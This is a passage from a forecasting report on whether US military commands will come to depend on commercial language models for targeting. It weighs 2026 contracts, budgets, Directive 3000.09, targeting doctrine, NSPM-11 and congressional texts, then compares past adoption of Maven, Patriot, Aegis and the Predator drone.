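A forecaster can learn little about level 3 from either kind of wording. Anthropic's restrictions would have stopped a level 5 weapon and perhaps some level 4 systems, but they did not prevent the military from having Claude summarise every target file or letting officers approve strikes on the summaries alone. A forecaster who saw the restrictions as a barrier to dependence would have been wrong about level 3, which matters most here.

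The new wording removes one obstacle to levels 4 and 5. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, so "lawful" doesn't exclude them. But permission can come before use. Reflection, one of the eight companies, had not publicly released any model when it got its agreement.

According to Warren, the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" wording. In her letter, she asked for the full text and whether all eight companies had the same terms. Some of them may have kept restrictions that Anthropic was refused. She also asked whether the department uses AI to select targets at any stage, which tools it uses and how it checks their accuracy. Detailed answers would improve this forecast more than all the budget tables combined.

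Contract terms on switching a model off are more closely related to dependence. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, agencies must write contracts so that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the agencies rely on (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026)). A careful buyer would want the same protection for payroll software, so a general clause like this should change the forecast very little.

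More specific contract terms would shift the forecast further. If a contract required OpenAI to restore a failed model on the targeting network within ten minutes, at any hour, somebody would have worked out that the command could manage without it for ten minutes but not for a day. A right to keep an old version running for two years after OpenAI retired it would suggest that the command had built and tested its procedures around that version. The public descriptions of the contracts mention neither term.

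### What the totals hide

The Pentagon's headline figure for AI and CJADC2 in 2027 is $58.5 billion. Of this, $46 billion is for an "AI Arsenal", which the Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) describes as secure data centres filled with AI chips. Maven and the Joint Fires Network account for about 4 percent of the total. The data centres could eventually run language models for targeting, but they could equally be used for other work, such as weather forecasting. The money depends on a separate budget bill that Congress had yet to pass.

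Even the $1.5 billion for Maven covers computer vision, maps, data connections and language tools without separating them. The language tools could be a tiny part of it and still be load-bearing. Imagine that a model reads forty reports for each of 1,000 target files a day, and that each report is about 750 words long, or 1,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens:

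> 1,000 files × 40 reports × 1,000 tokens = 40 million tokens a day
>
> 40 million tokens × $10 per million = $400 a day, or $146,000 a year

If running the model on classified networks cost fifty times as much, the bill would be $7.3 million a year, about 0.5% of the Maven request. A command could come to rely on a model for every strike it approves without a visible change in the budget.

Spending in classified programs is harder to trace. The 2027 request includes $58.7 billion for classified research, 17 percent of all military research money. A secret targeting program that cost $500 million a year would be less than 1 percent of the classified total. The 58 percent increase over 2026 isn't evidence of AI spending either, because the public tables don't divide it by purpose.

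Spending on autonomous weapons is easier to see. The Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million in 2026, though all but $1 billion depends on the same separate budget bill as the data centres. If Congress provides the money, that would make levels 4 and 5 more likely for AI in general, but would raise the odds much less for commercial language models, since such weapons can rely on small vision models.

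Maven's user count can't keep doubling every six months for much longer. It was 20,000 in May 2025, and at that rate it would be 80,000 in May 2026, 160,000 in November 2026 and 1.28 million by May 2028, which is about the size of the entire active-duty force. The November 2026 figure is an extrapolation that nobody has confirmed.

Even if the 160,000 figure is right, a forecaster can't use it to work out how many strikes depend on a language model. One command might have 10,000 users who mostly track fuel and spare parts, and 50 reviewers who open the original reports before they approve a target. Another might have 500 users, and 50 reviewers who read only the model's summary. The second command is at level 3 despite having fewer users, and the first may not be.

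The department has used this kind of number as proof of success. In May 2026 it announced that more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Warren criticised the figure for measuring only quantity. If "tens of millions" means 50 million, the average user wrote fewer than two prompts a week, which means few users could have depended on the tools.

### Which signals should move a forecast

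The most informative budget decision would be one that removed the human alternative to language tools. If a command cut half its targeting analysts and told Congress that the tools now did their work, it would depend on the tools to keep up its pace of targeting, whether or not it had before.

So far the evidence on alternatives is mixed. The Army's C5ISR Center has issued a *Request for Information (RFI)* asking companies what they could offer to replace JADOCS, the Army's current targeting and fire-planning software. This early step doesn't commit the Army to a purchase, and the replacement would be another targeting system. The 2027 budget request nearly triples development money for the older Global Command and Control System, to $124 million, and adds $23 million to maintain weaponeering code, which is presumably conventional software. These budget lines suggest that the Pentagon expects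 to keep using some older tools. However, the Army's research line for tactical command hardware and software falls from $433 million to $43 million, though the Army may have moved the money to another line, as the Pentagon did with part of JADC2.

A forecaster can weigh each signal by estimating its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal would be if the command depended on language models than if it didn't. Multiplying the current odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The earlier estimate of a 40 percent chance that Central Command is at level 3 for pace in late 2026 corresponds to odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. A signal four times more likely under dependence raises the odds to 2.67, or a probability of 73 percent. The ratios below are judgements, and their ranking is more reliable than their exact values.

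| Rank and signal | Times likelier under dependence | 40% becomes | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The command cuts analysts or retires its fallback because language tools do the work | 4 | 73% | Mixed evidence on older software, and no staffing figures |
| 2. A contract guarantees round-the-clock repair of the language tools on the targeting network | 3 | 67% | None known |
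| 3. The command pays to train targeting staff on the language tools but not to practise without them | 2 | 57% | The Army's eight-hour course, which covers Maven as a whole |
| 4. Maven as a whole gets program status and continuing funds | 1.2 | 44% | Feinberg's order, and a spending plan to 2031 |
| 5. A frontier-model contract gets a higher ceiling, or Maven gains users | 1.05 | 41% | Four $200 million ceilings, and perhaps 160,000 users |

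The ratio for Maven's funding is low because the Pentagon would probably fund Maven generously even if nobody used its language tools. The 40 percent estimate also assumed that Maven's use would be wide and lasting, so Feinberg's order and the 2027 request shouldn't raise it again. They matter more for later years, because a command that can count on Maven until 2031 has five years to reorganise its staff around the software. Congress would have to cut the JADC2 line heavily to change that.

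The signals also overlap. A command that retires its fallback will probably want a repair guarantee too, so multiplying 4 by 3 would count much of the same evidence twice. If both signals appeared, a combined ratio of perhaps 6 would be safer and would raise the estimate to 80 percent.

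## Reading doctrine, directives and law

The Pentagon's spending plan makes it likely that Maven will still be running in 2031, but it doesn't show what officers will be allowed to delegate to the language tools by then. The rules on this are set out in strategy memos, directives, doctrine and statutes, which differ in whom they bind and in whether they usually come before or after the practices they cover.

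### Who has to follow which document

A *strategy memo* from the defense secretary might order the Pentagon's AI office to build, by July, a language model tool that sends a surveillance drone back to the warehouse whenever two reports disagree about the missiles. The memo binds the offices it gives tasks to, and it normally comes before the practice it is meant to start. A *directive* is standing policy for the whole department until a later one replaces or cancels it. *Joint doctrine* sets out how the services fight together and draws largely on past operations. Commanders should follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise, so it leaves them more discretion than a directive does. *Service doctrine* adapts joint doctrine to one service's procedures. A *statute* binds the secretary and the president too, and Congress often passes one only after a practice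 has caused trouble. A *presidential memorandum* binds the departments, but the next president can cancel it in a day.

A policy's date can be a misleading guide to when the weapons it covers appeared. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012 and includes a review by senior officials. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through that review. Either weapons that required the review hardly existed in those seven years, or officials had classified them as something else.

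The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 mostly because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, according to Breaking Defense, and called the changes relatively minor. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, so a forecaster might have mistaken the release for a response to language models.

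### What Directive 3000.09 covers and leaves out

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires most autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and by three before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, that its testing was realistic, and that trained operators can switch its functions off. Air defences that protect bases and ships don't need this review if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need".

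The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the belief that such a rule exists among the myths about American policy.

The directive's most important gap for language models is its exclusion of systems "that are not weapon systems". Suppose ChatGPT ranks a warehouse first among 300 targets, an officer approves it, and an aircraft drops a guided bomb. The bomb is part of a weapon system, and a person chose its target. The ranking software isn't a weapon system, so it needs no review under the directive, even if its ranking effectively determined which building the bomb would hit. The law of war and the department's AI principles still apply to the people involved.

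The directive also lets software inside a *semi-autonomous* weapon identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. The directive sets no minimum review time and does not require the operator to open anything besides the model's summary. A command could therefore reach level 3 on this report's scale, where strikes depend on the model, without breaking a rule.

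The directive is stricter about level 4, where the model starts the strike unless somebody stops it. In an earlier example, an officer approved every missile launcher within a ten-kilometre square as a target, and a model then struck them one by one. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group" in advance, but its glossary excludes a general class of targets or a type, such as a particular model of tank. "Every launcher in the square" looks much more like a class than a group, so the weapon would probably count as autonomous and need senior approval or a waiver. Just Security finds it unclear how tightly bounded a group must be. That doubt is fair for a tank formation that has scattered, but less so for a whole category of equipment. The loophole in the draft level 4 question is therefore narrower than it first looked, at least while the 2023 wording stays in force.

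CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands munitions, if that software can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The extended definition would cover a language model that can send the order to fire. It would still exclude Maven as CSIS has described it, because a user orders each strike, even if that user has read very little.

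### The January strategy and the unpublished doctrine

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the memo behind the department's AI Acceleration Strategy. It set up seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge, Agent Network and a simulation project called Ender's Foundry concern fighting. Open Arsenal and Project Grant concern intelligence and deterrence, while GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are mostly for office work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the memo also gave the Pentagon's AI office authority over decision-support software.

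Another order Hegseth issued that day had quicker effects. Vendors would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models by the department, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February, Anthropic refused to drop its limits, but by 1 May eight other companies had agreements that allowed "lawful operational use". The contracts followed the order in less than four months, which makes this the clearest case in 2026 of a text that came before a practice. However, the practice it changed was contracting, and nobody has shown that it changed how an officer handles a target file.

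The Pentagon approved new joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg reported on it on 25 June. The text is still not public, but *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, reproduces phrases from Bloomberg's report. In the most important one, the doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as an evolution from today's systems, which have a human in the loop.

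Much depends on what "actions" means. Wondrasek takes it to mean strikes, so a commander would go from starting strikes to monitoring them. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, describes a smaller change, in which AI could start certain steps of the targeting process under a human supervisor. A step might be sending the drone back to the warehouse or forwarding the file to the lawyer. Neither would be level 4, because neither starts a strike. Amoussou's reading seems safer because it infers less from a single phrase. A defence official also told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, but the official was talking about tools now in use, while the phrase in the doctrine is about later ones.

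The doctrine reportedly also warns about "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". None of the published phrases requires a specific check, such as having the reviewer open a second source, so each command may be free to decide what counts as over-reliance.

A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from various operations. The war with Iran had begun only weeks before the approval, so it can't have shaped much of the text. The Pentagon began putting AI into planning before the doctrine was approved. Amoussou mentions Thunderforge, a project for that purpose that began in March 2025.

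The U.S. Air Force quickly followed the joint publication with a new edition of its own targeting doctrine, released on 1 May. According to the service's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the new edition incorporates the joint publication's updates, including 50 revised definitions. The summary covers civilian harm and dynamic targeting but doesn't mention AI, although another entry on the same page, about weapons of mass destruction, does. Perhaps the joint text's passages on AI are short, or the Air Force did not think they changed its procedures yet. Either would be a reason to read the sentence about AI-initiated actions as a statement about the future.

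### NSPM-11 and the directive that has not appeared

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to give their national security staff prompt and wide access to the best frontier models. It gives agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in models from several vendors. It also replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject.

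The memorandum's clause that stops vendors from disabling a system covers any AI that "our men and women depend on for their missions". That could include a logistics tool, so the wording is not an official finding that strikes depend on AI. The memorandum protects the supply of models but does not require anyone to practise working without them. A commander who is confident that no company can switch the model off has one less reason to maintain the older method, so the clause could make dependence on AI somewhat more likely.

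Under the definitions, a system has "controllability" if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person who only watches meets that definition, as does one who approves each strike. The definition is therefore consistent with the targeting doctrine's phrase about human monitoring and would not rule out level 4. It is doubtful that such monitoring works at speed. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

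The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, but lets them grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as "operational imperatives". Each exception requires a written report to two White House advisers within 30 days. A report that a targeting command could not operate without a certain model would be much better evidence of dependence on a vendor than anything officials told reporters about Claude. The reports aren't public, so a forecaster would need a leak or a congressional request to see one.

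Hegseth had 90 days to issue a new Directive 3000.09, so it was due on 3 September. No new version seems to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update and withheld it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum that called for the update did not require its publication, and also provided for a classified annex. Until a new version is published, forecasters have only the 2023 wording, which officers may no longer be using.

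In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). All three are worth checking in the new version. For language models, the most important change would be to the exclusion of systems that are not weapons, and for level 4, to the sentence that keeps a general class of targets from counting as a group.

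A new definition of human judgement could matter just as much. Deveraux (2026), a monograph published on a Pentagon website, agrees with critics that the term needs defining, but argues that people always control lethal autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. If the Pentagon adopted that view, a drone that found and attacked a truck with no further human input would still count as being under human control. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues instead for "meaningful human control", which would presumably be harder to satisfy. Official promises of human control will therefore mean little until the Pentagon chooses a definition.

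NSPM-11 also ordered a general policy on the use of AI in national security systems, due the same day as the new directive. Maven very probably counts as such a system. The policy could cover the language tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, so it may be the more relevant of the two documents.

### Agent Network and the new command

On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced that it had launched Agent Network, one of the seven projects. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The AI office is working on the network with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. It builds on Palantir's software and on tools from Lumbra, a newer company. The release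 also mentions frontier AI companies but doesn't name them.

The release also contains an assurance that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This excludes only levels 4 and 5. Suppose an agent detects trucks loading at the warehouse, collects the reports, matches the trucks with an aircraft on alert and presents three options, and the commander picks one. The use would be at level 2 if the commander's staff spent an hour on the original reports, and at level 3 if nobody opened any of them. The assurance would hold in both cases because a person made the selection.

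With continuous scanning, the agent also decides when something deserves attention, which a person used to decide. If it doesn't flag the trucks, the commander has no options to review and may never learn there was a decision to make. A test of Agent Network would need to count the events it missed as well as the bad options it offered. The department promises rigorous testing but has published no results.

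Autonomous Warfare Command concerns levels 4 and 5 more directly. In April, Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified command", a body below the top rank, as CSIS reports. By 30 September the plan had grown into the military's 12th combatant command, on a par with Central Command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). The command is meant to bring together and improve drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), so the plan has gone beyond an announcement.

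Drones can run on small vision models, so the new command is only weak evidence about commercial language models at levels 4 and 5. It could matter more for level 3, because the draft question asks whether *any* combatant command depends on commercial models, and this one would count. Central Command has people who remember how to build a target list by hand, but a command that hires its first staff in 2027 and gives them language tools on the first day might have no slower method to fall back on. If someone switched the tools off, its output could fall by more than half at once. But the command may spend its first years buying drones and training crews for other commands, and it would then approve few strikes itself.

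### Congress and the talks with China

The House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence authorisation act address different aspects of military AI. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House text would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. It names planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations. That would extend the rules to much of the warehouse example, from the first summary to the choice of bomb. The House text is the only American text of 2026 whose published wording clearly reaches level 3. However, the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself, and could meet the requirement with another call for appropriate judgement.

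The Senate text focuses more on weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the text calls for human judgement but does not detail what that would involve. It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with such weapons to Congress. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". A law built on that principle could leave level 3 unrestricted, because an officer who approves a strike based only on a summary also has a conscience.

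Congress had not passed the act by early September, and no agreed text seems to be public. It usually finishes this bill in December, so the outcome could be known soon. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill, had only been introduced by 8 June. Most bills never get further, so its title is no reason to change a forecast.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), writes that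 Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Without a joint text, neither government has accepted the other's wording. Even Bessent's version would allow everything up to level 3, and probably level 4 too, since a person who can cancel a strike is involved in it.

### Turning wording into evidence

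A forecaster can code each text by what verb it uses for the AI, who has to act before a strike goes ahead, and what staff must be able to do without the model. A model that *informs* or *recommends* can be at level 1, 2 or 3, depending on what people do with its output. A model that *initiates* an action may be at level 4 if that action is a strike. Adverbs also matter, because "does not select targets" would be a stronger promise than "does not autonomously select" them.

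| Text | The AI's part | Who must act before a strike | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Identifies, cues and ranks in semi-autonomous weapons; selects and engages in autonomous ones | An operator selects the target, unless the weapon counts as autonomous | Leaves level 3 alone; allows 4 and 5, mostly after senior review |
| January strategy memo | "Any lawful use" | Whoever the law requires | Removes vendors' limits on 4 and 5 |
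| Joint targeting doctrine, April | "Initiates actions" | Unclear; a person monitors | Allows 3; looks ahead to 4 if "actions" include strikes |
| NSPM-11, June | Supports missions that troops "depend on" it for | Not specified; control means monitoring and correction | Compatible with 3 and 4 |
| Agent Network release, June | Scans, and presents options | A commander decides | 2 or 3 |
| House text for 2027 | "Support, recommend, or materially influence" | Left to Pentagon guidelines | Would regulate 2 and 3 |
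| Senate text for 2027 | Mainly autonomous weapons | A person, in a way the text does not detail | Would regulate mainly 4 and 5 |
| US–Chinese statements, November | Not specified | Humans "involved" or "in control" | Would exclude 5 at most |

None of these texts, as published, requires a fallback, so the table has no column for one. Directive 3000.09 requires that trained operators be able to deactivate a weapon's functions, but switching a tool off is much easier than doing its work afterwards. Requiring all targeting staffs to practise without language tools for a week each year would make them less likely to depend on those tools to keep up their pace. A rule could also protect analysts' judgement by requiring them to record a view before seeing the model's output. Wondrasek describes a similar proposal by Eli Talbert, in which the software hides its confidence score until the analyst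 has written down an initial judgement.

How much any of this should change a forecast depends on whether doctrine leads practice, and there are good reasons to think doctrine is mostly aspiration. Officials created a review process for autonomous weapons in 2012, and seven years later they apparently had no weapon to submit to it. CJADC2, the plan to connect every sensor and weapon, has been policy for years, yet CSIS complains that it still lacks a single clear definition. Commanders used Claude in the war with Iran before the April doctrine existed, so they evidently did not need doctrine to authorize it. People who write doctrine also have an incentive to mention AI whether or not any unit is ready to use it.

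A sentence in doctrine can help people who want to do something new. A program manager can cite it in a budget request, a contractor can design systems to fit it, and an instructor can teach it to officers who will run targeting staffs in 2030. A lawyer who would have objected to an AI-initiated strike as contrary to doctrine can no longer do so. The "any lawful use" order shows how quickly the department can act on a text when its leaders care about it.

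The aspiration argument is stronger for level 3, and the permission argument for level 4. A command can drift into level 3 because officers stop opening the original reports, and no 2026 text forbids that or is needed to allow it. Such texts are almost as likely to exist whether or not Central Command depends on a model, so their likelihood ratio should be about 1.1 at most, which would raise the earlier 40 percent for pace to 42. Level 4, however, requires someone to build a system that gives the order to fire and someone else to approve it. The April phrase is perhaps twice as likely if US forces will reach level 4 by the end of 2028 as if they won't. A starting estimate of 5 percent, used here only to show the arithmetic, would then rise to about 9.5 percent.

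A new Directive 3000.09 could move the level 4 estimate further in either direction. If it let an operator approve a whole class of targets in advance, a ratio of 3 would be reasonable. If it extended senior review to software that starts strikes, the ratio should fall below 1, perhaps to 0.6. If guidelines under the House text made commands measure how often reviewers catch a model's errors, they might do little to stop dependence, but they would make it more likely that someone could prove that dependence by 2031.

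## Past adoption of military software as a guide to timing

Forecasters can infer little from a rule that permits armed forces to depend on language models about how long they will take to do so. If armed forces usually took twenty years to become dependent on a new system, a 40 percent chance that Central Command already depended on these models in late 2026 would look far too high. Forecasters estimate such delays from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to suggest a typical delay.

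Four dates matter in each case: the first trial, the first use in combat, the start of routine use, and the point at which operations depended on the system. Public sources usually give the first two. Nobody announces when operations have come to depend on a system, so that date has to be judged, as far as possible, by the removal test.

### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Maven is the closest precedent because language models now run inside it. In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Maven's team of six to bring modern image recognition into a war zone within months. The team started with drone video because the Pentagon had far more of it than analysts could watch, and an error in counting cars was unlikely to kill anyone. That December, Allen (2017) reported that the first algorithms were already supporting missions against ISIS and had won strong praise from users.

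Katrina Manson's book describes the first deployment very differently and places it in Somalia. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), says special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help. In one raid an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. A forecaster who had relied on the praise in December 2017 would have expected the military to depend on the software several years too early.

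Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018. In June of that year Google, its best-known supplier, announced that it was pulling out after thousands of its employees signed a petition against the work, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*. This had little effect on operations. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Meanwhile, Palantir was building the platform that became the Maven Smart System.

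The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing that platform for targeting in 2020. Probasco describes 90-day cycles in which developers changed the software and soldiers then tried it in an exercise, with at least 21 companies taking part. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to find possible Russian targets and gave the Ukrainians their locations, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

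Central Command spent about a year trying Maven's computer vision in exercises, then began using it in operations after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Schuyler Moore, the command's technology chief, told Bloomberg News that "October 7th everything changed" (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). On 2 February 2024 the algorithms helped narrow the targets for more than 85 American strikes in Iraq and Syria. But a separate AI tool that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon "frequently fell short" of humans in exercises, so parts of the system matured at different times.

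The best evidence of dependence is in *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. It reports Central Command's claim that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day after adopting data-sharing and processing tools from a Pentagon experiment. CSIS credits Maven with a gain of the same size. If the claim is right, removing the tools would have cut the command's daily pace by about 90 percent, so it depended on them by April 2025. Claude had reached classified networks only five months earlier, so it probably contributed little to that gain.

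GAO also casts some doubt on the most quoted figure for language models. Officials told GAO that advanced AI might one day let the XVIII Airborne Corps process 5,000 targets a day, up from 55 in one operation. Manson gives the same number for Maven's daily capacity with language models. The 5,000 may therefore have started as a hope for future systems, which would make the supposed fivefold gain weaker evidence that Central Command depends on language models.

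### Automatic modes in Patriot and Aegis

The Army fielded the Patriot air-defence system in January 1984 with instructions not to use its automatic mode. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and the software was more likely to misidentify objects.

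Patriot crews first used the automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles. Intercepting a missile took too many steps in too little time for people to control each one, so crews depended on automation for this task from the first shot. Their wider trust in it grew after the war. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and ignored warnings about relying on the automatic mode.

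In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired 11 times at what the system had classified as ballistic missiles. Two of those engagements brought down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. After the first, commanders left the automatic mode on but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer who wanted only to prepare for an engagement ordered the launchers to "ready", but did not understand or remember that this would let the system fire automatically, and it fired at the F-18.

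According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the general in charge of air-defence artillery worried afterwards about "unwarranted trust in automation". Such trust resembles dependence on software for judgement, and it had developed at some point in the 12 years after the first combat use.

The U.S. Navy's Aegis system shows that a force can depend on software for information without letting it fire by itself. The Navy put the Aegis radar on a test ship in 1973 and commissioned the first Aegis cruiser in 1983. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) credits the cruiser with helping to manage thousands of risky air intercepts during the Lebanon conflict that year. The whole ship could run automatically, but according to NavSource, an online naval archive, crews used only semi-automatic modes.

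Commanders wanted Aegis mainly for its display, which combined radar detections into a clear picture of the sky. Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*, by the naval historian Norman Friedman, reports that force commanders soon moved aboard the cruisers because the best information was there. In 1985 a cruiser's crew used the picture to direct fighters through a crowded night sky to an airliner carrying terrorists. Aegis ships later linked their computers into a network. The Aegis display is probably the nearest parallel to a language model's summary, because it shaped what officers decided even when a person controlled every shot.

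### The Predator's two careers

The Predator drone first flew in 1994 and began unarmed surveillance over Bosnia in 1995. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the Air Force took 38 days to deploy a version with a laser that could mark targets for other aircraft. Officials then started removing the lasers because they were "not part of the program", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009).

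General John Jumper had the drone's lasers restored and asked for missiles as well. The first estimate was five years and about $15 million, but Jumper offered three months and $3 million. By Air & Space Forces Magazine's count, the drone qualified to carry Hellfire missiles in 61 days. The magazine reports elsewhere that the drone first fired one in flight on 16 February 2001 and used one in combat in Afghanistan on 7 October.

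Ground forces took much longer to organise their operations around the drones. By early 2010 troops in Iraq and Afghanistan couldn't "imagine conducting operations" without the drones' video, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Indispensable Weapon* (2010). The magazine heard this from airmen who worked on the drones and had reason to praise them, but the growth in patrols supports their claim. The troops depended mostly on the camera, and even drones that could fire missiles spent most of their time watching.

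### A network that is still unfinished

The Pentagon began its plan for joint all-domain command and control, now called CJADC2, in 2019. The original aim was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that this was now widely seen as unrealistic. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks declared a "minimum viable capability" in February 2024, according to GovCon Wire's *3 Progress Areas as DOD’s CJADC2 Enters 2025*. Fourteen months later, GAO found that several commands still couldn't explain how their projects contributed to the plan.

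Many of the obstacles were organisational. Officials often could not share data because of its classification, and the officials GAO interviewed did not know of anyone working on a solution. The intelligence agencies and the military used different data standards. Some companies used proprietary connections that made it hard to link their software to anyone else's.

However, the experiment behind Central Command's tenfold gain was part of the same effort. Evidently, one command can come to depend on a tool while the department-wide plan is still unfinished. The individual tool is therefore a better guide than the plan for the draft level 3 question, because a single command could settle it.

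### The reference class

| Case | First trial | First combat use | Routine use | Operations depended on it | Wait after first combat use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven as a whole | 2017 | December 2017 | About 2022 | By April 2025 | About 7 years |
| Maven Smart System for targeting | 2020 | 2022, in support of Ukraine | About 2024 | By April 2025 | About 3 years |
| Patriot's automatic mode, for missile defence | By 1991 | 1991 | 1991 | 1991 | None |
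| Patriot's automatic mode, for judgement | By 1984 | 1991 | 1990s | By 2003 | Up to 12 years |
| Aegis's radar picture | 1973 | 1983 | Mid-1980s | About 1985 | About 2 years |
| Aegis's fully automatic mode | By 1983 | Not established | None, by NavSource's account | No evidence | Unknown |
| Predator for surveillance | 1994 | 1995 | By 2004 | About 2009 | About 14 years |
| Armed Predator | February 2001 | October 2001 | By 2008 | About 2009 | About 8 years |
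| CJADC2 as a whole | After 2019 | Parts only | Parts only | Not by April 2025 | Unfinished |

The dates for routine use and dependence are the least certain. A date given with "by" is the latest likely date, so the actual wait may have been shorter.

### Fitting an adoption curve to the Predator

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The *logistic curve* describes this pattern:

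> N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the number in use at time t, K is the ceiling that number approaches, and e is about 2.718. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is. At date t₀, the number reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest.

This curve can be fitted to the Air Force's drone patrols because several sources counted them. One patrol keeps a drone over an area around the clock. The figures below combine the counts for 2004, 2007 and 2009 in *The Indispensable Weapon* with counts from the U.S. Air Force's *Predator combat air patrols double in 1 year* and three Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, *Predator, Reaper CAPs Soaring*, *The Reaper Harvest* and *At Last, 65 CAPs*. The counts cover slightly different mixes of aircraft. A rough fit gives K = 70 patrols, r = 0.55 a year and t₀ = August 2009.

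| Date | Patrols reported | Patrols on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5 | 4 |
| June 2007 | 10 | 16 |
| May 2008 | 24 | 23 |
| Spring 2009 | 34 | 32 |
| December 2009 | 39 | 38 |
| Early 2011 | 50 | 48 |
| May 2014 | 65 | 65 |

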